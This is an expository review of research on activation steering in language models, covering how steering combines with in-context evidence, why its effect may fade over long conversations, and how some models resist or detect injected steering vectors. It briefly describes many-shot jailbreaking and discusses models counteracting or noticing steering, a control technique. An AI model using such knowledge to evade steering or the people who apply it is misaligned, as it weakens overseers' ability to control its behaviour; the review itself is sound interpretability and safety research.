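The added term does not contain h, so the push is the same whatever the conversation has been about. That is also how a change in the prior would behave, since a prior does not depend on the evidence. Writing a for w·d and b for the unsteered log prior odds gives the full formula:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The baseline, b + γN^(1−α), moves as the number of examples N grows, but the steering effect is a·m at every N. On this account, the change in steering effect should be zero however far the context moves the baseline.

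The formula also predicts when behaviour will switch. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise, without any examples, the model is exactly balanced or already favours the persona. With the invented values b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the unsteered model switches at 16 examples. Steering with strength 1 lowers this to 4 if it is towards the persona and raises it to 36 if it is against. Because later examples add less evidence, each extra unit of opposing strength delays the switch by more examples than the previous unit.

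### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models rarely adopt by default: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The answer matching the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would not have produced the persona.

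They gave Llama-3.1-8B between 0 and 128 answered examples, steered one layer at a range of strengths, and recorded the probability of the persona's answer to a new question. They averaged this probability over 100 random sets of examples for each combination of steering strength and number of examples. This produced 725 averages per persona, which they fitted with four parameters: a, b, γ and α.

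To check the fit, they repeatedly left out a few neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. Correlations were similar in two other models, with 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossovers in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B.

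The fit is impressive for so simple a formula, but the 0.98 correlation is weaker evidence about fading than it seems. With many examples in the context, the model gives the persona's answer almost every time at any steering strength. If the baseline log-odds are 5, steering that adds 2 produces a probability of 0.999, and steering that adds 1 produces 0.998. Steering could therefore lose half its strength in long contexts with hardly any effect on the correlation. The crossover result is more informative because it comes from the steep part of the curve, where a change in the steering effect would be visible. The test held out steering strengths but not context lengths, so it shows little about conversations longer than those it used.

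Taimeskhanov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analysing a simplified model of next-word prediction that has learned its training data perfectly and is steered with a difference-of-means vector. In this model, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here α is again the steering strength, and M(z) measures how much more likely the token was in the examples with the concept than in those without it. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore shift by an amount that does not depend on the context. In tests on eleven real models, covering concepts such as joy, evil and depression, the probability of the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the steering strength increased.

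The same mathematics shows why steering that shifts each word's log-odds by a constant amount may not shift a formal tone by a constant amount, since a tone involves many words. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds of one formal word and 1 to those of another, relative to every informal word. If the context makes the first word nine times as likely as the second, steering raises the log-odds of using either by about 2.9. If the context reverses that preference, the same vector raises them by only about 1.5. The vector's apparent strength would depend on the context, even in a perfectly additive system.

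### Steering against what the context supports

In most of the best-known persona experiments, steering and context push in the same direction. A legitimate override more closely resembles the opposite case, where the examples in the context support the persona and the vector pushes against it. The same conflict arises when the vector steers towards formality while the user asks the model to talk like a pirate.

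Bigelow and colleagues found that negative steering moved the whole learning curve to the right. The model needed more examples to adopt the persona, but it usually did so when given enough of them. Viewed alone, the steered curve makes it appear that the vector suppresses the persona for a while and then suddenly stops working. In the formula, the vector's contribution doesn't change at that point. The evidence keeps growing slowly, and the probability changes quickly because the log-odds are passing through zero.

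The same curve describes many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving until the model does the same. An attacker's examples and a user's sincere request for a pirate persona both count as evidence in the formula, which has no term for who has the authority to change the model's behaviour. A good fit can show that the context outweighed a constant steering push, but judging whether it should have depends on the labels that raters assigned beforehand.

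A real request also differs from a pile of examples. "Talk like a pirate from now on" is one sentence, and nobody would expect its influence to grow as N^(1−α). Fortunately, an experimenter doesn't need that part of the formula to test whether steering and context add. The worth of a request can come from the unsteered model:

worth of the request = baseline log-odds with the request − baseline log-odds without it

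If the effects of steering and the user's request add, the request should shift the steered model's log-odds by as much as it shifts the baseline. In the worked example, the baseline fell from 0 to −4, so the steered log-odds should fall from 2 to −2. A result of −3.5 would mean that the steering effect had shrunk from 2 to 0.5.

Tan and colleagues came close to running this test. They built steering vectors for 40 sets of questions in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, both trained to follow instructions. They applied vectors built under one prompt while a different user or system prompt directly asked for more or less of the trait. Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts were mostly still easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, however, steering had less effect under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen.

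The team measured differences in logits, so the squeezing of probabilities near 0 and 1 can't explain the loss. The rank correlation of 0.89 would be the same even if every effect had halved. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model's behaviour differed more between the two prompts, but these correlations were weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The results suggest that a steering effect largely survives an opposing instruction but doesn't stay exactly constant.

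### Evidence that the push can change

The most direct recent test of the additive account used coin tosses, for which the right answer is easy to calculate. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a record of heads and tails and asked for the next outcome. They built a difference-of-means vector from records with 75 per cent heads and records with 25 per cent. They then added new tosses and measured how much of the steered difference remained.

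The results depended heavily on how they applied the vector. In one version they added it once, at the last few positions of the record, and did not steer the later text. In Llama-3.1-8B this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference in the record would have. But after sixteen new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the steered difference remained, compared with 42 per cent of a natural difference of the same kind. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24 per cent of the steered difference remained, compared with 43 per cent of the natural one. The natural records went through the same new tosses, so a general compression of the scale can't explain the gap.

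A neutral passage about a town library, as long as the sixteen tosses, did not weaken the steered difference in either model, and in Llama-3.1-8B the difference grew by more than half. The difference had disappeared only when the added text was new evidence. Li and colleagues suggest that these models store an answer without a count of the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out how firmly to hold it. A vector added once puts no tosses in the text, so on this account the models have no evidence to reread for the steered answer.

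Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34 to 61 per cent of the steered difference after sixteen tosses, while the natural record kept 29 per cent. This may be because three-quarters of its layers carry information forward in a running summary instead of attending to every earlier token. But it is also newer and larger, and it was the only model with this design in the steering tests.

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues does not cover a vector added only once, because their steering acts on the whole computation that processes the examples. When Li and colleagues kept the vector in place at every position, the results came closer to that formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main test model of Bigelow and colleagues, the vector added a constant amount to the log-odds however many new tosses followed. In Qwen3.8-27B, the amount grew with the number of tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the vector did not change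 the initial prediction but shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 after new tosses. Steering did not simply wear off in either Qwen model. Predicting coin tosses is a narrow task, however, and steering toward heads may behave differently from steering toward a formal tone.

There is also some reason to doubt the idea that evidence leaves a prior intact. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly a model favoured one answer over another, then showed it a candidate answer from a tool or a user. One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, with a calculator that reports 137. They describe the result as

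final log-odds = weight × original log-odds + push from the candidate

An ideal Bayesian would use a weight of 1, as the additive formula does. The measured weights were below 1 for all twelve models and eight subjects, and between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Outside information seems to reduce the influence of what the model already favoured, in addition to adding its own influence.

If a steering vector acts like a prior, this could make its effect fade even when nothing is wrong with the vector. With a weight of 0.4, a push of 2 would shrink to 0.8 after one such message and to 0.32 after two. This is only an inference, because Kawada and Kellis did not steer their models' initial preferences. It also seems less likely to apply when an engineer adds the vector at every token, because the push then continues after the message arrives. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found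 that new evidence left a persistent push unchanged in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Where the additive account has been too little tested

Bigelow and colleagues treat each concept as a choice between two options, the persona and its absence. They also tested one task with three labels, in which the model had to learn scrambled names for positive, neutral and negative news, and the formula's predictions still correlated with the results at 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science. Everyday steering often targets traits like these, because many models are already fairly formal and polite.

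A conversation offers many more options than three. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate their happiness, sadness and other emotions after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and steering shifted them throughout the story. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger, so a measure of only "sad or not" would have missed part of the effect. The team did not try to fit a formula for the evidence, because the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text. That is reasonable, but the strongest support for the formula still comes from a setting where every example points the same way.

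The vectors all came from one method, the difference of means. In the story experiments, difference-of-means vectors worked when added at a single layer. Vectors taken from the weights of a linear probe had almost no effect at a single layer because later layers cancelled them, but they worked when added across seven layers. An engineer who builds vectors another way can't assume a constant push.

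Most of the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. A test on Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98, so size alone doesn't seem to make the formula fail, at least up to 70 billion parameters. But the larger model took up the persona after only a few examples, which left less context over which to check whether the steering effect stayed constant. Nobody has published this test on the strongest current models, whose internal activations outsiders can rarely access.

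In one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The model may represent the personas in a way that a linear direction can't capture, or the vectors may have been poor. Either way, a flat, low curve in such a model would not be evidence of decay, because there was no steering effect to lose. A study of steering decay first has to show that the vector works in short contexts.

The formula also covers only moderate steering strengths, from −3 to 3 for some personas in Llama-3.1-8B and from −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer fell back to chance, even after many examples. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved more generally that when a vector is added at every position in a transformer, the output comes to depend only on the vector as the strength grows without bound. The prompt has no effect at that extreme, so the effects of the prompt and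 the vector can't be additive.

### What a departure from additivity would mean

Suppose an experimenter does all this carefully and finds that, in the same conversations and at a moderate steering strength, the log-odds effect is 2 without the pirate request and 0.5 with it. This would show that the vector's effect depends on the context, and that the simple sum is wrong for this model and this request.

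A drop in the measured steering effect would not show that the signal had weakened inside the network. The request might have changed which formal words were likely, as in the two-word example, or lowered the probability of every word that was likely before. The same drop would occur if later layers cancelled the signal.

A departure from additivity also would not show that anything had gone wrong. In the additive example, after a legitimate request for a pirate, the steered model is formal 12 per cent of the time and the unsteered model 2 per cent. The extra 10 points are wrongful holding, because the vector keeps pushing towards formality after the user has asked for something else. A better steering method would have no effect after such a request and its full effect after ten turns about train times, so it would depart greatly from additivity in exactly the contexts where it should.

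## Loss of steering when the request has not changed

Suppose the formal model's score falls even though the user asks only ordinary questions and the raters label every turn "hold". The engineer added the same vector at every word, so the cause must be the surrounding conversation. By turn 12 the model is processing a long history that includes its own steered replies, and these conditions differ from those in which the engineer built and tuned the vector.

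### Unsteered text in the history

When an engineer steers only the replies, the system prompt and the user's messages stay in the cache unedited. Through attention, they pull the model towards its ordinary behaviour, or towards the behaviour requested in those messages, and the steering applied at the current token has to outweigh that influence.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shows, in a single-turn comparison, how much it can matter whether steering acts on the prompt as well as the reply. A system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to hide its own mistakes, while a constant vector pushed it towards honesty. A judge model scored the replies 24 out of 100 for honesty without steering, 75 when the vector acted on every token, including the prompt, and 38 when it acted only on the reply, at the same layer and strength. The scores for compassion,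 in the same order, were 25, 78 and 62. Most of the honesty gain therefore came from changing how the model encoded the prompt.

The same mechanism might make steering fade over many turns, but this is conjecture. In an ordinary chat, dilution may even lessen as steered replies fill more of the history. If each question has 50 tokens and each reply has 300, the steered share of the history rises from zero at the start of the first reply to about 85 per cent at the start of the eleventh. Dilution should be worst when the user pastes in long documents, which none of the long-conversation tests below did.

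### Edited states in the cache

The cache could also cause the opposite problem, oversteering. Later tokens are steered directly and also attend to the edited keys and values of earlier ones, so repeated edits could compound, as Belitsky and colleagues warned.

How far steering edits can compound depends on where the engineer applies them. Suppose the vector is added after layer 20 of 40. Layers 1 to 20 compute their keys and values before the edit, so their part of the cache contains no edited states. At the end of layer 20, a new token's state is exactly what it would have been if someone had written the same history by hand. Only layers 21 to 40 attend to edited states, and they take a weighted average, so doubling the number of steered tokens does not double the added effect of earlier edits. That effect should level off once most of the history is steered. Steering several layers allows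 more compounding, because the upper edits are applied to states that the lower ones have already changed. Steering can also compound through the text, since an odd sentence becomes input to the first layer.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the influence of the cache directly and found that edited states stored there had almost no effect on later words. A steering vector pushed Qwen3-1.7B, which reasons in writing before it answers, away from paragraphs of doubt that open with words like "Wait" or "But". The push was as large as the state it was added to, but it was applied only at paragraph breaks, about 3 to 5 per cent of tokens. Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers, totalling 1.93 million tokens, with and without the pushes. At tokens directly after a steered break, the push multiplied the probability of the token in the transcript by a median of 793. The push could affect the remaining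 tokens only through the cache, and there the median multiplier was 1.00, with 99.1 per cent of multipliers between 0.8 and 1.2.

The steering did not fade either. In an earlier test on 120 maths questions, Vitenko counted how many paragraphs showed doubt at each stage of an answer. Without steering, 42 per cent of paragraphs 6 to 10 showed doubt, as did 47 per cent of paragraphs 31 to 50. With steering, the figures were 0.4 per cent and zero. With a random vector of the same length added in the same places, they were 40 and 43 per cent, so the effect depended on the steering vector's direction and not just its length. The steered text also became less repetitive as the answers went on.

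With scores this close to zero, the steering could have weakened somewhat without a visible change. In the 6th to 10th paragraphs, it lowered the log-odds of doubt by about 5.2. If that effect had halved by the 31st to 50th, about 6 per cent of those paragraphs should have shown doubt, which would probably have been noticeable. If it had shrunk by a fifth, only about 1 per cent would have shown doubt. The count also relied on English words, so it may have missed doubts expressed in Chinese, which the steered model switched to in 37 per cent of its attempts at competition problems.

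These were also single long answers with no user turns. Vitenko suggests that the edits may not have built up because they changed so few tokens, and cites earlier work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. But Vitenko did not vary the share of steered tokens, so this remains a guess. Steering every token can't be enough by itself to make a conversation incoherent, because one method in the next test steered every token for twenty turns and its output stayed mostly fluent.

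### Repetition and the model's own replies

A model that imitates its own formal replies should stay formal, though one informal reply may lead to more. Imitation can also damage the text by making it repetitive. A strong steering vector makes a few words much more likely. Once the model repeats one of them, another repetition becomes even more likely, because the first is now in the history and the vector is still raising the probability of the same words.

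Xenos and colleagues ran the longest test of steered conversations, using Qwen3-8B for 20 turns. They steered towards five concepts: textures, drug regulation, negative reviews of art, mathematics, and islands and other places. Each method produced 30 conversations. After an opening request, the user sent a fixed series of follow-ups that referred back to the conversation without naming a subject, so the user never asked for more or less of the concept. A judge model rated concept and fluency separately from 0 to 2, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1.

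Their own method subtracts the average activation over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. To filter out incidental topics and style, it then keeps only the part of the difference that lies along directions in which the target's examples vary more than the others do. They compared it with plain difference-of-means steering, a system prompt asking for the concept, and several other methods, including Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activations in several layers. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

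| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The joint score in the last column falls for the system prompt and all three steering methods, but for different reasons. With the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but expressed the concept less often. With difference-of-means steering, the concept appeared about as often as before, but the replies fell into repetition loops. With the new method, too, only fluency declined. The joint score can therefore fall sharply even when the concept has not faded.

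The concept score can also mislead, because the judge was told to ignore grammar and coherence. A reply that repeats the names of islands over and over can still pass. The steady 50 per cent for difference-of-means steering therefore shows that the vector was still affecting the output, but not that the steering was still useful. Of the replies that passed on concept, about 71 per cent were also fluent in the early turns, but only 20 per cent were in the late turns.

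Each percentage in the table is based on about 90 replies from 30 conversations. The rise from 95 to 98 per cent therefore amounts to two or three replies and is best read as no change, while the fall from 93 to 80 amounts to about twelve. The fluency ratings are also rough. In a separate check on single replies, the judge's fluency scores correlated only weakly with human ones (0.19), mainly because people gave most replies full marks. After the first turn, the judge no longer rated whether replies were relevant to the request, so a model that talked about islands in response to every question could have scored well.

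Difference of means may have done poorly partly because the team chose each method's settings on the first turn only. Weaker steering might have lasted longer. Constant steering did better in the multi-turn part of *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, where the compassion vector had almost the same direction as a difference of means (cosine similarity 0.99).

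In those conversations, the steered model played the assistant, under a system prompt telling it to behave badly, and an unsteered copy played the user. In 20 honesty scenarios, the user asked about a different hidden part of the assistant's failure on each of five turns. In 40 compassion scenarios, a distressed user sought support for ten turns. Steering restored honesty and compassion throughout. The persistent questioning may have helped in the honesty scenarios, since a later denial would contradict an earlier admission. Under constant steering, the assistant stayed coherent in the honesty conversations but became less coherent as the compassion conversations went on.

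To measure repetition, the experimenters counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that had already appeared. Both counts rose even without steering, since a longer history offers more chances of a match, but constant steering added the most repetition. Two selective methods added less, and they kept the compassion conversations coherent. The one with the least repetition uses the rule

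h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise,

where v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1, ρ is how far the state already lies along it, and m is the boundary between examples with and without the trait. If the conversation has already moved the state past the boundary, the rule adds nothing. This fits the idea that a constant push does harm by adding to what the history already supplies. But the selective methods also moved states less far along the direction overall, which could explain the difference just as well.

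Neither experiment switched the vector off late in the conversation, so neither shows how much of the late concept score came from the steering and how much from the model copying its earlier replies. The unsteered conversations can't separate these two effects, because their histories never contained the concept.

### Steering fitted on short prompts

Engineers usually build a steering vector and choose its strength using single requests, but the same vector at the same strength may have less effect after thousands of tokens of conversation.

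The best evidence for this comes from *DIAL*, although its edit is not a constant vector. DIAL is a small trained network that reads a written instruction and decides at every token how far to move the state. The core of its edit is

h′ = h + max(τ − u·h, 0)·u,

followed by an adjustment of length. The network chooses the direction u and the threshold τ afresh for each token, and leaves the state alone if it is already past the threshold. It learned to do this from single requests with no earlier conversation.

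To test DIAL over several turns, the experimenters put ten separate requests into one conversation for each concept held out of training, and specified the concept only once. They compared DIAL with an instruction in the first user message and with a fine-tuned version of the model given a cue at the start of its first reply. They used Gemma-2-9B and scored concept expression from 0 to 2.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
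|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model with a cue in its first reply | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The request at turn 7 may offer less opportunity to express the concept than the one at turn 1, so the experimenters also gave DIAL the same requests without the conversation history. Over turns 2 to 10, its concept score was 0.65 lower in the conversation than on the same requests alone. The unsteered model scored only 0.16, so losing this baseline could explain only a small part of the drop. This is the clearest case of steering decay in these studies, because the requests and the target stayed the same and only the history differed.

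Almost half of the fall from 1.55 to 0.69 came between the first turn and the second. Unless the second request was awkward, this looks more like the effect of having any history at all than like gradual dilution. Unsteered text is also an unlikely cause, because DIAL edits the prompt as well as the replies.

The experimenters then trained a second version with the same design and data, except that half of the requests came after one to four unrelated turns, each 200 to 700 tokens long. Its overall score, which combines concept, fluency and relevance to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, whereas the original version's score had dropped to 0.75 by turn 10. The improvement therefore extended well beyond the four earlier turns seen in training. Training took 12 hours on one graphics processor instead of about 4.

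The repair shows that steering can survive a long history, but it doesn't show exactly what had gone wrong. The new version may have learned to steer more strongly whenever there was a history, which would offset a loss from any cause. In the original version, the amount added may have shrunk, because the network recomputes it at each token. A constant vector can't fail in that way. Xenos and colleagues' vectors, which also came from single prompts, kept their concepts for 20 turns, so fitting on short prompts risks fading but does not guarantee it.

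The fine-tuned model's first reply expressed the concept more strongly than DIAL's and stayed in the history, but its second reply lost most of the concept. Training on longer conversations did not help. One good example in the history was evidently not enough for the model to carry a concept over to an unrelated request by imitation, although ten might be. The same model still scored 1.35 at turn 10 when the experimenters repeated the cue in every reply, so the length of the conversation had not made it incapable of expressing the concept.

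### Taking the vector out again

Steering would be less vulnerable to a long history if the added vector started a process in the model that continued without it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this within a single forward pass, the run through the layers that produces one token. They added a vector at an early layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had turned the vector into a representation of their own, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

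The tasks were short word problems, such as changing a verb from present to past or translating from English to Spanish. The vectors came from the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts that demonstrated the task correctly, and the test prompts contained the same examples with their answers shuffled. Seven vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and seven in Llama-3.1-8B initially had a clear effect. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless this was done late in the network, at about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. Unrelated vectors could also affect the answer at those layers, so the effect's survival there is weak evidence of a lasting task representation.

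The subtraction is an imperfect test, because if the intervening layers had already removed part of the vector, subtracting all of it would leave a push in the opposite direction, which could cancel a real but modest lasting effect. Still, the result suggests that steering depends on the added vector remaining in the residual stream through most of the network, so a later layer that cancelled part of it could also weaken the behaviour.

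The experiment steered one token and tracked the effect through the model's layers, not across the turns of a conversation. Across turns, steering can persist through the cached states and the text it produced. But Vitenko found that the cached states carried almost no effect, and the fine-tuned baseline compared with DIAL lost the concept even while its own example was still in the context. An engineer who wants the behaviour at turn 12 should therefore expect to still be applying the steering then.

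That may damage the text, because the push can be very large. Shih and colleagues compared the vectors with the difference that correct examples naturally made to the model's state at the same layer. The vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It had almost no effect when they shrank it to the natural size. They studied only one task in each model and chose tasks on which steering worked well, so other vectors may push less strongly. Repeated pushes of this size could plausibly produce the loops that Xenos and colleagues saw, but nobody has connected the two measurements.

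### Persistence when nobody changes their mind

The user never changes the request in these experiments, so the reported losses can't be context tracking. DIAL, which asks each request on its own, shows that steering can decay, but Vitenko's results over fifty paragraphs and Xenos and colleagues' results over twenty turns show that it doesn't always. The studies differ in model, behaviour and method, so they don't provide a general rate of decay.

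The studies also contain no clear example of the decline that the model steered toward a formal tone seems to show, where the same vector is added at every word and the tone relaxes while the text stays sound. Constant vectors that worked at the start either kept their concept or damaged the text. Concepts clearly faded under prompts, under the fine-tuned model's single cue and under DIAL's adjustable edit. The results might differ for a formal tone rather than concepts such as islands or compassion, or over a hundred turns rather than twenty. But an engineer who sees a constant vector "wearing off" should check the fluency scores, and whether the model is correcting itself back to the task, before concluding that the steering has weakened.

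Because the request never changes, these tests also can't detect wrongful holding. A steered model that still brings up islands at turn 20 might do the same even if the user had asked it to stop at turn 10. DIAL's repair raises the same worry. The earlier turns in its extra training were always unrelated to the request, so a network that learned to ignore the history would do well in training. Such a network would also ignore an earlier message asking it to drop the concept.

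## Models that correct themselves back to the task under steering

A steered model sometimes drops the steered behaviour partway through a reply, even though the user's question has not changed and the engineer is still adding the vector at full strength. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) recorded one such reply from Llama-3.3-70B in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. The user had asked how to calculate a probability, and the vector pushed the model towards human body positions. The reply began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability.

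McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, where the model recovers from irrelevant steering while it is still generating text. The recovery happens within one reply, unlike the gradual weakening of steering over a long conversation.

### Restarts under an irrelevant push

The experiment used 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to a recognisable topic. McKenzie and colleagues picked features at random, excluding abstract ones and any that the question itself would activate. They added the chosen feature's direction at one layer for every generated token, at a strength that lowered first-attempt scores to about 30 out of 100.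 Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92.

A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again. The judge then scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the vector's topic. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 replies, and restarting improved the answer in 3.8 per cent of all replies. In the four smaller models, one from the Llama 3 family and three from Gemma 2, restarts improved the answer in under 1 per cent of replies. No model restarted in any of 7,892 replies without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts, either directly or through the text it produced.

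Recovery was often incomplete. The second attempt at explaining probability scored 75, partly because it digressed into Snell's law, which belongs to optics. Recovery also depended on steering strength. Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, and much stronger steering produced repetitive text from which the model seldom recovered. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised successful restarts to 14.8 per cent. The source of the vector seemed to matter less. Vectors built from the model's activations on random Wikipedia titles gave a rate of 3.6 per cent, though that is only about ten of 278 replies.

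### Whether the off-topic text is enough

The model might restart because some internal process registers the disturbance in its activations, or simply because its text so far is off-topic and a correction is a plausible way to continue a wrong answer. McKenzie and colleagues separated these explanations with a prefilling control. They placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered replies at the start of an unsteered model's reply and let that model continue. If restarts required the vector, the unsteered model should not have produced any.

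| Condition | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, given the off-topic opening | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, on the same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

The off-topic text was therefore enough to cause a restart. Multiplying the two columns gives successful restarts in roughly 7 to 13 per cent of unsteered replies and 1 to 1.5 per cent of steered ones. The vector pushes replies off topic, but it also seems to make corrections rarer and less effective.

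The difference in restart rates is less certain than the difference in success. The control needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions on which the steered model tended to correct itself early, so the steered rate here is below the earlier 7.4 per cent. The steered replies also began without a prefilled opening, so some may have started on topic and had nothing to correct, whereas every prefilled reply began off topic. Continuing the same openings with the vector still on would be a fairer comparison.

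The unsteered model may have had another reason to reject the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted a random word as Claude's reply, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for that word to the activations before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect.

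In McKenzie and colleagues' steered runs, the off-topic text matched the steering already present in the activations, whereas the prefilled runs had no such match. If Llama resembles Claude in this respect, the steered model would have been less likely to reject its digression. The prefilling control would still show that text alone can trigger a restart, but the restarts in the prefilled runs might have partly different causes from those in the steered runs.

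### What keeps the answer on topic

After a restart, the vector still pushes the model towards body positions, yet the answer often stays on probability. The new on-topic sentences may be enough to keep it there. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues ran a matched-prefix control on 447 episodes where the model had recovered. They compared steered text in three conditions, using a simpler relevance score, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

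| Condition | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
| Steered, with no text supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered, after on-topic text from an unsteered model, matched in length to the text after the restart | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart, still steered | 54.5 |

Supplying on-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own restart raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may arise because the wording of the correction is a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, because the restart engages other internal processes, or because the model uses the steering itself as information about what to suppress.

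Selection could also make the half that on-topic text does not explain look larger than it is. The third condition came from episodes chosen because the restart had succeeded, while the new text in the other two conditions was not selected this way.

McKenzie and colleagues found some direct evidence that features inside the model contribute to self-correction. They paired questions with matching or shuffled answers and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Zeroing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2 per cent, so the drop was not a general effect of removing active features.

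However, about half of the 26 features showed no clear increase on mismatched answers or were more active on matched ones, so the set does not simply detect off-topic text. Removing all 26 also left most restarts intact. On 20 new questions, it lowered successful restarts from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but the counts are small, at about twelve replies before and nine after.

### What a count of restarts misses

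The judge counted only restarts that the model explicitly wrote out, so a model that drifted back to the question without writing "wait" would have scored zero. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that was meant to count any return to the topic, but it was unreliable. Replies it rated at 8 or more out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3 from a human rater, so the team did not use it for their results.

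Unannounced recovery may well be common in other settings. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games from a model that normally chose indie ones. When the text appeared as an earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but did not identify the text as foreign when asked in 28 per cent of cases. Counting only announced corrections would probably have missed many of these reversals, although the experiment used inserted text rather than a steering vector.

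A model can also announce a correction without improving its answer. After McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction, it restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. Counting phrases like "let me try again" would have overestimated how much the training helped.

The comparison does not show that size causes resistance. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five models, but they also differed in training and, across the two families, in architecture. The team steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41 per cent of the way through its layers, compared with 48 to 62 per cent in the others, so a larger share of its layers could respond to the steering. They chose that layer partly because the resistance was easier to interpret there.

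A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports a related pattern in Gemma 3 models. Its author asked what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered the models towards "owl". The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make them harder to steer even if they don't correct themselves. The test covered only three questions and used very simple vectors, so the result is at most a reason to run a larger test.

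### Detecting a vector without resisting it

Detecting steering might help a model resist it, and some models can occasionally detect it without special training. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that an experimenter might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, the model reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The production models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injected vector.

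A "yes" is weak evidence by itself, because the vector may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering also made "yes" more likely when the model was asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude and found no general rise in affirmative answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also reports evidence against a simple bias towards "yes" in the open models it studied, so this bias probably does not explain every case.

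Training makes detection far more reliable. *Steering Awareness* describes seven models trained to report when a vector had been added and to name it. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts absent from this training, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Detection still depended on the vector's direction. In Gemma-2-9B, it was near zero for vectors pointing in directions very different from those used in training.

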